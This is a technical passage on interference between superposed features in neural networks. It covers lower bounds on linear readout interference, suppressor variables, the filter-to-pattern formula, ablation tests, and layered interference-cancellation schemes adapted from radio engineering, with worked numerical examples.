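When the number of features F is larger than the number of dimensions d, R has no inverse, and no set of linear readouts can remove all the interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a standard argument to show how much interference must remain.

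1. Collect all the virtual weights in a matrix M with F rows and F columns, and scale each readout so that it passes its own feature at full strength. The diagonal entries of M are then all 1 and add up to F.
2. Every connection passes through d dimensions, so the rank of M is at most d. For such a matrix, the square of the diagonal sum is at most d times the sum of all squared entries.
3. The squared entries therefore add up to at least F²/d. The diagonal accounts for F of this, which leaves at least F(F − d)/d for interference.
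4. Dividing by the F(F − 1) off-diagonal entries gives the floor on mean squared interference:

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the floor is 1/273, or about 0.0037, which corresponds to a typical unwanted weight of 0.06. One other active feature therefore causes little error, but if 20 are active with strength 1 and their contributions have random signs, the readout is typically off by about 0.27.

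The scaling in step 1 is essential because, without it, shrinking a readout's entire output can make its interference arbitrarily small. Borobia and colleagues removed the scaling requirement in 36 optimisation runs, and the optimiser shrank the readouts almost to zero, which destroyed the signal along with the interference.

For the three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane, the floor is 1/4. The matched filter reaches it, because every overlap is −1/2, which squares to 1/4. No linear readout can improve the average for that network, so the extra neuron in the earlier example had to use a ReLU.

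Most sets of signatures aren't this regular, and for them a better readout than the matched filter usually exists. It minimises the summed squared interference while passing its own feature at full strength. Engineers call it the Capon beamformer, after Jack Capon's work of 1969, and its formula is

gᵢ = (SSᵀ)⁻¹sᵢ / ℓᵢ,  where ℓᵢ = sᵢᵀ(SSᵀ)⁻¹sᵢ

The number ℓᵢ is the leverage of feature *i*. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all features add up to d. The least interference that feature *i* can have is 1/ℓᵢ − 1, so only a feature with leverage 1 can be free of interference. The calculation assumes equally active features and no noise. Adding σ²I to SSᵀ accounts for noise and gives the direction of the MMSE readout.

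Adding a third signature, s₃ = (0, 1), to the two-feature example changes the best readout of feature 1 to (1, −0.293). The old readout, (1, −0.75), still removes feature 2, but it picks up −0.75 of feature 3. Its squared interference is now 0.56, which is worse than the matched filter's 0.36.

| Feature | Signature | Leverage | Squared interference, matched filter | Squared interference, best readout |
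|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The best readout of feature 1 has virtual weights of 0.366 from feature 2 and −0.293 from feature 3. Feature 3 is perpendicular to feature 1, so it did not interfere with feature 1 under the matched filter. Its weight of −0.293 is a side effect of correcting for feature 2. An auditor might conclude from this weight that feature 3 suppresses feature 1, and the overlap between the two signatures would not explain the weight, because that overlap is zero.

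### How much a linear readout can remove

When the load is high, even the best linear readout removes little of the average interference. Random directions in d dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so with matched filters their average interference is (F − 1)/(F − d) times the floor. Borobia and colleagues measured this ratio for random directions in 128 dimensions and found 2.00 at two features per dimension and 1.07 at sixteen. The best linear readout can thus halve the interference at the lower load but reduce it by only about 6% at the higher load. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, it can reduce the average interference from 1/256 to no less than 1/273.

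This average treats every feature as equally important. A readout can still remove interference from a few chosen features without adding much error from other sources. Removing the span of 20 random directions from a signature in 256 dimensions reduces its squared length by about 8%. After rescaling, the noise and the average interference from the remaining features rise by roughly the same proportion. This is worthwhile if the 20 features are much stronger or more often active than the others. Madhow and Honig's result is consistent with this, since the MMSE readout removes an interfering signal more completely as that signal's energy grows.

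Detection theory predicts that in a heavily loaded network, linear corrections will mainly cancel interference from strong and common features, while nonlinear parts handle the many rare ones. Only measurements of a model's reading weights could confirm this prediction.

### Learned directions compared with random ones

Researchers have sometimes taken interference close to the floor as a sign that training has found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues tested this reading by splitting the comparison into two ratios:

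- The geometry ratio divides the least interference possible for the given signatures by the floor.
- The readout ratio divides the interference of the actual readouts by the least possible for those signatures.

In the three-feature example, the floor on mean squared interference is 0.25. The best readouts have 0.282, and the matched filters have 0.333. The geometry ratio is therefore 1.13 whichever readout is used, while the readout ratio is 1.18 for the matched filters.

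The geometry ratio follows directly from the leverages:

d / (F(F − d)) × (Σᵢ 1/ℓᵢ − F)

The ratio equals 1 exactly when all features have the same leverage, d/F. Random directions in a high-dimensional space come very close to this without training. Borobia and colleagues drew seven random matrices with 4.5 to 85 features per dimension and found ratios from 1.0000 to 1.0005.

They then analysed 40 released matrices from five families of language models. Twenty-four were sparse autoencoder decoders. The other 16 were MLP output matrices from one small model, and their columns are the writing directions of neurons rather than of extracted features. They scaled every direction to length one, because differences in length alone can produce uneven leverage. All 40 matrices were further from the floor than a random matrix of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018, so even with the best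 linear readouts, the learned directions would interfere more than random ones.

The extra interference could have come from the way autoencoders are trained. Two released sets of dictionaries, trained with the same recipe and data, made it possible to check this. One set came from a trained model, SmolLM2-135M, and the other from a copy with random weights. In the ten layers covered, the ratios ranged from 1.011 to 1.135 for the trained model and from 1.004 to 1.007 for the random copy. Fitting an autoencoder therefore doesn't produce most of the unevenness by itself. This is good evidence that the unevenness reflects what the model has learned, but it comes from one small model.

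The geometry ratio depended more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B it was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30. In Pythia-160m it stayed near 1.07 while the number of features per dimension rose from 5 to 85. Some of the unevenness may come from related features that share directions because they occur together. The ratio counts this overlap as interference even when it is useful.

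Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features must be active before a theorem guarantees that some feature can't be recovered with any linear threshold. The learned matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random ones. The guarantee concerns the worst combination of active features, not typical inputs. The calculation also uses the same leverages as the geometry ratio, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

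All these measurements use only the released matrices. A direction that the autoencoder never uses still changes the leverage of the others, so two dictionaries that behave identically can have different ratios. Borobia and colleagues did not relate the ratios to reconstruction quality or to success in steering a model, and they did not compare the best readouts with the weights that later layers actually use. The results for language models therefore describe how the directions are arranged, but do not show whether the models have learned to cancel interference.

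### Small networks trained under two losses

Borobia and colleagues could also examine the readouts in a set of 400 small networks, some of them untrained for comparison. The task was to output ReLU(xᵢ) for every feature through a hidden layer with fewer neurons than features. Some networks were trained on the usual squared error and others on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had earlier found a pseudoinverse decoder in a network trained with the fourth-power loss.

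The table gives results for two features per neuron. Its lower half covers features that are either on or off. For these, a linear threshold can detect every feature, whichever others are active, as long as the total number of active features stays below the value shown.

| | 50 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry ratio, squared error | 18.6 | 25.0 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
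| Geometry ratio, fourth power | 1.0006 | 1.0003 | 1.0002 | 1.0001 |
| Geometry ratio, untrained | 1.019 | 1.010 | 1.005 | 1.003 |
| Detection limit, squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Detection limit, fourth power | 4.49 | 6.02 | 8.04 | 10.51 |
| Detection limit, untrained | 3.16 | 4.43 | 6.24 | 8.91 |

Networks trained with squared error represented features very unequally. At 50 neurons, leverage ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, so some features had a dimension almost to themselves while others were barely readable. Under the fourth-power loss, leverage stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. The geometry ratio clearly identifies networks trained with squared error, but it hardly distinguishes those trained with the fourth-power loss from untrained networks, even though the detection limits show that training improved their directions.

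That improvement may not continue in larger networks. The advantage over untrained directions rose from 1.3 to 1.8 active features between 50 and 200 neurons, then fell to 1.6 at 400. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the largest may have needed more. Borobia and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the advantage grows with network size. Their networks learned only one task, and they caution that the effects may not be the same size in deployed models.

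Being close to the floor doesn't guarantee that the features are distinguishable. If a network stores two features with identical signatures along each axis of its space, every leverage is 1/2 and the geometry ratio is exactly 1, but no readout can tell the two features on an axis apart.

Evidence of learned linear cancellation has to come from the readouts. An auditor can compare the model's actual readouts with matched filters for the same signatures. If the actual readouts have less interference than the matched filters, they are cancelling some of it. A readout ratio close to 1 doesn't show learned cancellation by itself, because the matched filter is already the best linear readout for regular arrangements like the three vectors at 120 degrees.

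High interference doesn't show that training has failed. Borobia and colleagues fixed random directions in some networks and trained only the readouts. The trained readouts had about 1.9 times the least possible interference, roughly what matched filters would have for random directions at this load. Yet they did 4.4 to 4.7 times better on the training loss than the readouts with the least interference. The hidden neurons apply a ReLU before the readout, so the best readout for the whole network need not minimise linear interference. When the directions were trained as well, the readouts had about 1.02 times the least possible interference, and their advantage on the loss rose to between 6.6 and 9.7 times.

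## Testing whether a helpful weight carries signal or cancels interference

In the two-feature example, feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the readout (1, −0.75) recovers feature 1 exactly. The second weight only cancels interference from feature 2. If the features are independent, with mean zero and mean square 1, deleting the first weight raises the squared error by 1.36 and deleting the second raises it by 0.36. Judged by the loss, both weights are useful and differ only in how much they help.

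Even a good ranking of the virtual weights doesn't set the cancelling weights apart. Arora and colleagues produced such a ranking on a copy of Olah and colleagues' model with 128 features, and keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full model.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians have known a version of this problem since the 1940s. A suppressor variable is statistically unrelated to the prediction target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A physiological marker indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's baseline differs between them. Sex alone does not predict the disease, but subtracting each sex's baseline from the marker makes a model more accurate. A doctor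 who sees that the model uses sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk.

The second coordinate of the activation vector is a suppressor variable too. Without noise, the vector is

a = (x₁ + 0.6x₂, 0.8x₂)

The first coordinate contains feature 1 plus a disturbance, and the second contains only the disturbance. The second coordinate carries no information about feature 1, but subtracting 0.75 times its value from the first reduces the disturbance there.

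Removal tests give credit to such variables, as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, proved for a simple two-class problem. One input carries the class plus noise, and the other carries only noise, which has correlation *c* with the noise in the first. Setting the second input's weight to zero in the optimal linear classifier raises the squared error by

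α²c²v

where *v* is the variance of the first input's noise and α is a factor that scales the weight vector to length one. The cost is positive whenever the two noises are correlated. Shuffling the second input's values between examples, another common test of importance, doubles it.

This distinction matters when auditing a model for use of a sensitive attribute. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use the attribute only to remove related variance from other inputs. A method that assigns importance to suppressors can't distinguish such a model from one that treats the attribute as evidence.

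### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers often train a classifier on recordings and then want to know which parts of the brain carry the signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that they can't tell this from the classifier's weights. The paper distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and each weight can serve both purposes. In one of the paper's examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the class as to the informative channel.

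Their formula converts a filter into a pattern. For a single readout g it is

pattern = Σg / (gᵀΣg)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. The numerator is the covariance of each coordinate with the readout's output, and the denominator is the variance of that output. In the two-feature example, Σ has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so for the readout (1, −0.75) the numerator is

- first entry: 1.36 − 0.75 × 0.48 = 1
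- second entry: 0.48 − 0.75 × 0.64 = 0

The output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is feature 1's signature. The pattern's second entry is 0, which shows that the second weight cancels interference.

This works because Σg is the sum of all signatures, each multiplied by the covariance between its feature and the output. The readout (1, −0.75) blocks feature 2, so only feature 1's signature remains. The matched filter (1, 0) lets feature 2 through, and the filter's pattern is (1, 0.35) even though its second weight is zero.

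The formula is also closely related to the equation for the MMSE detector, E[aaᵀ]g = E[x₁a]. For activations with mean zero, the left side is the numerator of the pattern. If feature 1 is uncorrelated with everything else, the right side is a multiple of its signature. The pattern of the best linear readout therefore points along the feature's signature, even with noise or more features than dimensions. In the earlier example with a third signature, (0, 1), the best readout of feature 1 was (1, −0.293). That readout still lets some interference through, but its pattern is again (1, 0). The auditor again needs only the readout and recorded activations.

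A readout that isn't optimal has a less clean pattern. For example, with a noise variance of 0.25, the decorrelating readout (1, −0.75) has the pattern (0.90, −0.13). Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern is only as reliable as the extraction of the signal. They also caution against relying on sparse weights, since a filter with few non-zero weights may extract a signal that is present in many channels.

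They tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data and a distractor 60%. The formula's patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true distribution of the signal over the channels, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the classifiers' weights. The distractor was independent of the signal, which the formula requires to give an accurate pattern. Brain researchers still use the method, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

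### Planted suppressors and deep networks

Wilming, Budding and colleagues compared the pattern formula with other explanation methods on data with known suppressors. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 small images each. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a linear classifier could use it to remove the distractor from the upper left. They scored each method on how well it ranked signal pixels above the others, where 1 meant a perfect ranking and 0.5 meant chance.

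The pattern formula and its close relatives approached a score of 1 when the signal was strong. Two methods based on shuffling a pixel's values levelled off at about 0.6, as did LIME, which fits a linear model around a single example. The shuffling methods gave more importance to the upper right corner than to the lower left, where the signal appeared without the distractor. Shuffling is a form of ablation, so ranking weights by ablation should lead to similar mistakes. These data were linear, which favours the pattern formula.

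*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to networks with ReLUs, using a method called PatternNet. A ReLU outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a neuron's weights have to cancel distractors only on inputs where the sum is positive. PatternNet therefore estimates one pattern from those inputs and another from the rest. It then works backwards through the layers, using patterns in place of weights.

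Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier. They subtracted each neuron's estimated signal from its input and measured how well a linear readout could reconstruct the neuron's output from what remained. A good estimate of the signal leaves little to reconstruct. Estimates based on the neuron's weights removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers they did little better than random directions. The learned patterns did much better throughout. This is partly expected because the researchers derived the patterns from the same criterion, but that doesn't explain why the weights did so poorly.

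The result suggests that the direction of a neuron's weights depends largely on what the neuron has to suppress. It is weaker evidence about superposition, because a distractor here is any variation unrelated to the neuron's output, and the inputs to an image classifier are correlated for many reasons besides superposition.

In another test, Kindermans and colleagues replaced patches of an image with their average colour, starting with the patches that a method rated most important. The classifier's confidence fell fastest when the two-part patterns were used to rank the patches. A single linear pattern for each neuron did worse than the raw weights, so the linear formula can't be applied unchanged to a network with ReLUs. *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt, 2018) applied a related method, PatternAttribution, to text classifiers and found its explanations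 meaningful.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) reports that PatternNet did poorly on non-linear tasks with planted suppressors. The paper proposes PatternLocal, which approximates the model near one input with a linear function and applies the pattern formula to the data around that input. In the paper's example, the three features are u + d, v − d and d, and the class depends on the sign of the product uv. The best classifier uses the third feature to remove d from the other two before multiplying them. A linear approximation generally gives the third feature a non-zero weight, while PatternLocal gives it an importance of zero.

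The proof that this value is zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it requires a wide neighbourhood. In a very small one, the data vary about equally in every direction, so Σ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the pattern is approximately proportional to the weight vector. The neighbourhood must be wide enough to include the distractor's natural variation but narrow enough for a linear approximation to hold.

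On a benchmark of 64 × 64 images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes also moved and rotated against correlated noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better. None of these studies applies the formula to the reading weights of a language model.

### Ablation with and without the interfering feature

A weight that cancels interference should matter only when the interfering feature is active. An auditor could therefore delete a weight and measure the rise in error with that feature active and with it absent. No published study appears to have run this test on individual weights. The following figures are derived from the two-feature example.

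| Deleted weight | Rise in squared error, feature 2 active | Rise in squared error, feature 2 absent |
|---|---|---|
| First (1) | 1.36 | 1 |
| Second (−0.75) | 0.36 | 0 |

Without the second weight, the output is x₁ + 0.6x₂, so the error comes entirely from feature 2. When feature 2 is absent, the activation vector is (x₁, 0), so the second weight multiplies zero.

Testing only two conditions may not be enough. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines self-repair, in which other parts of a language model seem to compensate when researchers remove one part. In the True/False task it covers, the compensation came from connections already in the weights, and its size changed roughly linearly with the size of the intervention. Setting a component to zero or to its average therefore tests only one arbitrary intervention size. In the two-feature example, we can vary the size by multiplying feature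 2 by a factor *k*. Deleting the second weight should then increase the loss by 0.36k², which is 0.09 at half strength and 1.44 at double strength. If the increase doesn't fall to zero as *k* does, the weight also does something besides cancelling interference.

The auditor can make feature 2 absent in two ways. One is to select inputs on which it is inactive, but these may differ from the other inputs in further ways. The other is to subtract x₂s₂ from the activation vector, which requires an accurate direction s₂. Suppose the auditor's dictionary gives (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, yet the subtraction leaves (−0.2, 0.2) times x₂ in the vector. Deleting the second weight then appears to lower the squared error by 0.08, when the correct change is zero.

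If a ReLU follows the readout, the auditor also has to consider whether feature 1 is active. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, which occurs when only one of two features is present, from simultaneous interference, which occurs when both are. Suppose feature 2 has the direction (−0.6, 0.8), so the cancelling weight is +0.75. If we delete this weight and only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the readout is −0.6 and the ReLU sets it to zero. If both are active at strength 1, deleting the weight lowers the readout from 1 to 0.4, a squared error of 0.36.

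If each feature is independently active on 2% of inputs, both are active on one input in 2,500, and deleting the weight raises the average loss by only 0.00014. With the original overlap of +0.6, the interference passes the ReLU whenever feature 2 is active, and deleting the weight raises the average loss by 0.0072, fifty times as much. An auditor should therefore measure the increase separately for inputs where only feature 2 is active and inputs where both features are.

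### Features that occur together

Suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.5. The readout (1, −0.75) still returns feature 1 exactly, and its second weight still does nothing except cancel feature 2. But the pattern becomes

s₁ + 0.5s₂ = (1.3, 0.4)

The second entry is no longer zero, because feature 2 is now evidence about feature 1. Brain researchers may want a pattern to include related activity, but including it would lead an auditor to overlook a cancelling weight. This doesn't affect the ablation test, because deleting the second weight still raises the loss by 0.36 when feature 2 is active and doesn't raise it when feature 2 is inactive.

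Correlation can also make the overlap itself useful, as with "December" and "Christmas". The toy models of Elhage and colleagues stored correlated features in perpendicular directions when there was room, and otherwise placed them close together, with positive interference. Prieto and colleagues studied this effect in their autoencoders by comparing how well a network reconstructs a word on its own and in context. If interference were always harmful, a word would be reconstructed best on its own. The network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" in isolation, but in real text it captured more than half of the word's variance. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained the word. This experiment resembles the ablation test, but it removes the other features instead of changing the weights.

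The ablation test would wrongly count such helpful weights as cancelling. Deleting a weight that uses "December" as evidence for "Christmas" does no harm when "December" is absent. The pattern formula does better here because "December" varies with the output.

A weight can have two plausible interpretations. Prieto and colleagues found that the contributions of the twelve months to "Christmas" nearly cancel when all the months are present, so some months must lower the readout for "Christmas". A negative weight from one of these months could be evidence that the text is not about Christmas, or it could offset the contribution from "December", and it may well do both.

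Linear tests also cover only some of the words. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to their standard. Another 4,073 required a non-linear decoder.

### When the task requires inhibition

Some tasks require one feature to suppress another. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and the task is to output x₁ − 0.6x₂, so the correct readout is (1, −0.6). Deleting the second weight raises the loss by 0.36 when feature 2 is active and has no effect when it is absent, just as with the cancelling weight. The ablation test therefore mislabels this functional weight as cancelling. The pattern formula classifies it correctly, because the pattern's second entry is −0.44 rather than zero.

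Both tests fail on the medical example. Feature 1 is the marker, equal to z + 0.6x₂, where z indicates the disease and the independent feature 2 determines the baseline. With perpendicular directions, the readout (1, −0.6) returns z. A network with unlimited dimensions would also need this subtraction, because the disturbance comes from the data rather than from superposition, so the second weight is functional. Yet its pattern entry is zero, and the error increases from ablation are again 0.36 and 0.

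If the auditor knows the feature directions, they can also separate these cases by checking how the weight changes the virtual weight from feature 2. A cancelling weight moves the virtual weight towards zero, while required inhibition moves it away from zero. This check, too, has been derived but still needs testing on trained networks.

| Role of the second weight | Second pattern entry | Cost, feature 2 active | Cost, feature 2 absent | Virtual weight from feature 2, without and with the second weight |
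|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling, independent features | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.6, then 0 |
| Cancelling, correlation 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.6, then 0 |
| Required inhibition | −0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0, then −0.6 |
| Required removal of a baseline | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0, then −0.6 |
| Cancelling and inhibition together | −0.35 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.6, then −0.6 |

The last row is the earlier readout (1, −1.5), whose second weight serves both purposes.

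*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of inhibition in small trained networks. One task was to output the absolute values of six numbers, which requires no inhibition between them. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer, inputs also simultaneously excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Another task was XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is active. A network can compute XOR as OR minus AND, so the inhibition from AND is necessary even without compression. The compressed XOR networks showed both kinds of inhibition.

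This kind of required inhibition is harder to recognise when features are sparse. If each XOR input is active half the time, the pattern over OR and AND is (0.5, −0.5), and the inhibition is obvious. If each is active 10% of the time, the pattern is (0.99, −0.01). The inputs are then rarely active together, so AND hardly varies with the output, and its weight of −1 looks like a cancelling weight.

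Hamblin and colleagues had only indirect evidence for InceptionV1, a large image classifier. They reasoned that a strongly interfering feature should excite and inhibit many later units at once, so the same images should produce strong opposing effects in many of them. They examined 20 random units per layer and found that this was increasingly true in deeper layers, while the images that activated each unit most strongly still differed almost entirely between units. This is consistent with more superposition in deeper layers, but it can't identify which inhibitory weights the task requires. They think a clean account of inhibition in these layers will probably first require better methods for separating the features.

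## Recognising cancellation that is spread over several layers

The readouts considered so far cancel interference with a single weighted sum. A network with several layers can also cancel it in stages. One layer estimates a feature, a later layer subtracts that feature's contribution, and another reads a weaker feature from what remains. No single weight then contains the whole correction, so an auditor has to trace it from layer to layer. Radio receivers use the same strategy, and engineers know a good deal about how it fails.

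### Subtracting the strongest feature first

Suppose two signatures overlap by 0.6, and their features have values 5 and 1. The matched filter gives 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.6 for the strong feature and 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.0 for the weak one. The first estimate is 12% too high and the second is four times the true value, so it makes sense to trust the strong feature first, as successive cancellation does.

1. Take 5.6 as the estimate of the strong feature.
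2. Subtract its expected contribution from the weak feature's reading: 4.0 − 0.6 × 5.6 = 0.64.
3. Use this result to correct the strong feature: 5.6 − 0.6 × 0.64 = 5.22.
4. Subtract again: 4.0 − 0.6 × 5.22 = 0.87.

Every further round cuts the remaining error to 36% of its previous size, so the next value is 0.95.

The shortfall in step 2 is lost signal. The estimate of the strong feature contains 0.6 of the weak one, so the subtraction removes all of the interference and also 0.36 of the signal. The result would still be 0.64 if the strong feature had the value 50. Dividing it by 0.64 would give the decorrelating readout. The order of subtraction matters. A receiver that started with the weak feature's reading of 4.0 would reduce its estimate of the strong feature to 3.2 and then read the weak one as 2.08.

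*Analysis of a simple successive interference cancellation scheme in a DS/CDMA system* (Patel and Holtzman, 1994) studies this approach for phones whose signals arrive at very different strengths. Practical systems at the time used power control to make the signals arrive at similar strengths. A neural network has no obvious equivalent, since a feature's strength often carries information.

A radio receiver can do better than 0.64 because the possible symbols are known in advance. If the strong signal can only be 5 or absent, the receiver can decide whether it is present and, if so, subtract exactly 0.6 × 5 = 3. The weak feature's reading then depends on whether that decision was right.

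| Decision about the strong feature | Weak reading if it is present | Weak reading if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | −2 |
| Absent | 4 | 1 |

A correct decision recovers the weak feature exactly, but a wrong one does more damage than no cancellation. If the strong feature is absent, the subtraction changes the weak feature's reading from 1 to −2. Engineers call this error propagation, because the next stage uses the wrong value to correct other features. The linear estimate avoids this failure. When the strong feature is absent, the strong feature's matched filter outputs 0.6, and the weak feature again comes out at 0.64.

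### Correcting all features at once

Parallel cancellation updates every feature in the same stage, using the estimates from the stage before. Varanasi and Aazhang (1990), in *Multistage detection in asynchronous code-division multiple-access communications*, proposed a detector with repeated stages of this general kind. In the linear version, with y for the matched-filter readings, R for the matrix of overlaps and I for the identity matrix, each stage computes

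new estimate = y − (R − I) × old estimate

For the two features above, the estimates swing from one side of the correct values to the other.

| Stage | Strong feature | Weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (matched filter) | 5.60 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 5.22 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 5.08 | 1.39 |
| Limit | 5 | 1 |

If the stages settle, the new estimate equals the old one, and the equation becomes R × estimate = y. The solution is the output of the decorrelating detector. *Large deviations for eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices* (2007) explains that the stages settle when all eigenvalues of R lie between 0 and 2. The eigenvalues, which measure how much R stretches certain directions, are 0.4 and 1.6 here, so the stages settle.

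A third feature that overlaps with both others by 0.6 raises the largest eigenvalue to 2.2. If all three features have the value 1, their first readings are 2.2 and the next three stages give −0.44, 2.73 and −1.07, because each stage overcorrects the one before. Grant and Schlegel (2001) found in *Convergence of linear interference cancellation multiuser receivers* that, with random signatures, linear parallel cancellation diverges when the load exceeds only about 17%, or one user for every six chips. Motani and Brown (2001) proved in *On the Convergence of Linear Parallel Interference Cancellation* that above this load, after many stages, at least one user's error rate alternates between values above and below one half, the rate that random guessing would give.

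A network in superposition has a load above 100%, far beyond this limit. The eigenvalues of R sum to the number of features F, and at most d of them are non-zero, where d is the number of dimensions, so the largest is at least F/d. Plain parallel stages therefore diverge for some inputs once there are more than two features per dimension.

Smaller steps prevent the divergence. *Large deviations for eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices* describes a version that divides each correction by a number M larger than the biggest eigenvalue, but this version needs more stages. In the three-feature example with M just above 2.2, the difference between two features has an eigenvalue of 0.4, so each stage removes only about 18% of the error in it. Getting within 10% takes 12 stages, and few networks could use that many layers for one correction.

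Even unlimited stages would not reduce linear interference below its lower bound. For the three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane, the damped process turns an input of (1, 0, 0) into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is the matched filter's output, (1, −1/2, −1/2), scaled by 2/3.

### What a ReLU changes

Adding a ReLU after each stage works much better. When the three features in the plane had the values (1, 0.4, 0), a single layer returned (0.8, 0, 0) and the weak feature vanished. Each pair of features has an overlap of −1/2, so each cancelling connection has the weight +1/2. Repeated parallel stages, starting from the readings 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, give the following results.

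| Stage | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The weak feature reappears in the second stage because the first stage's estimate of feature 1 accounts for the weak feature's negative reading. The method works here because all values are non-negative and one feature is absent. It doesn't help when all three features are equally active.

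Communications engineers also put nonlinear functions between the stages. According to Brown (2002), earlier results suggest that parallel cancellation with hard decisions outperforms even the decorrelating and MMSE detectors in some cases. The best possible set of decisions is a fixed point of this process, so a receiver that reaches it stays there, but the process doesn't always reach it.

Tan and Rasmussen (2005), in *Nonlinear MMSE Multiuser Detection Based on Multivariate Gaussian Approximation*, derived a softer version that already looks like a network layer. For symbols of +1 and −1 that are equally likely, the estimate of user *k* is

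mₖ = tanh[(yₖ − Σⱼ≠ₖ Rₖⱼmⱼ) / v]

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and v is the noise variance plus an allowance for interference from users whose symbols are still uncertain. As the estimates become more certain, v shrinks and the decisions become sharper. The process is not guaranteed to converge. In the paper's experiments, it always converged when users were updated one after another, but the parallel version converged only if each new estimate kept part of the old one.

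### Cancellation written as weights

In all these schemes, the connection from one feature to another is the negative of their overlap. Neuroscientists arrived at the same rule for sparse coding, the task of explaining a signal with as few dictionary elements as possible. *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012) uses the locally competitive algorithm, in which each unit has an internal value u and an output s that is zero until u passes a threshold. With A for the matrix of signatures and b for the matched-filter readings, the internal values change at the rate

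(1/τ) [b − u − (AᵀA − I)s]

where τ sets the speed. The matrix AᵀA holds the overlaps, so a unit inhibits others in proportion to its own output and their overlap. Without a threshold, the units would settle at the decorrelating detector's output. The threshold stops units with small values from inhibiting anything.

For the features with overlap 0.6, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and each active unit outputs the amount by which its internal value exceeds the threshold. If the strong feature has the value 5 and the weak one is absent, the readings are 5 and 3. The strong unit settles at an output of 4.5 and reduces the other's internal value to 3 − 0.6 × 4.5 = 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the false reading of 3 disappears. If the weak feature is present with the value 1, the outputs settle at about 4.69 and 0.69. The threshold removes a false detection but also shrinks genuine signals.

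Learned iterative thresholding (LISTA) turns a similar procedure into a feed-forward network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes

new estimate = threshold(W₁ × input + W₂ × old estimate)

and training sets the two matrices. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) proved that if such a network is to recover sparse signals ever more exactly as layers are added, its matrices must become linked. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) restates the condition as

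W₂ − (I − W₁A) → 0

The product W₁A is the matrix of virtual weights from the features to the layer's readouts. In the deep layers, the off-diagonal entries of W₂ must approach the negatives of the unwanted virtual weights. LISTA networks are useful test cases because an auditor knows in advance which matrix does the cancelling and what it should contain.

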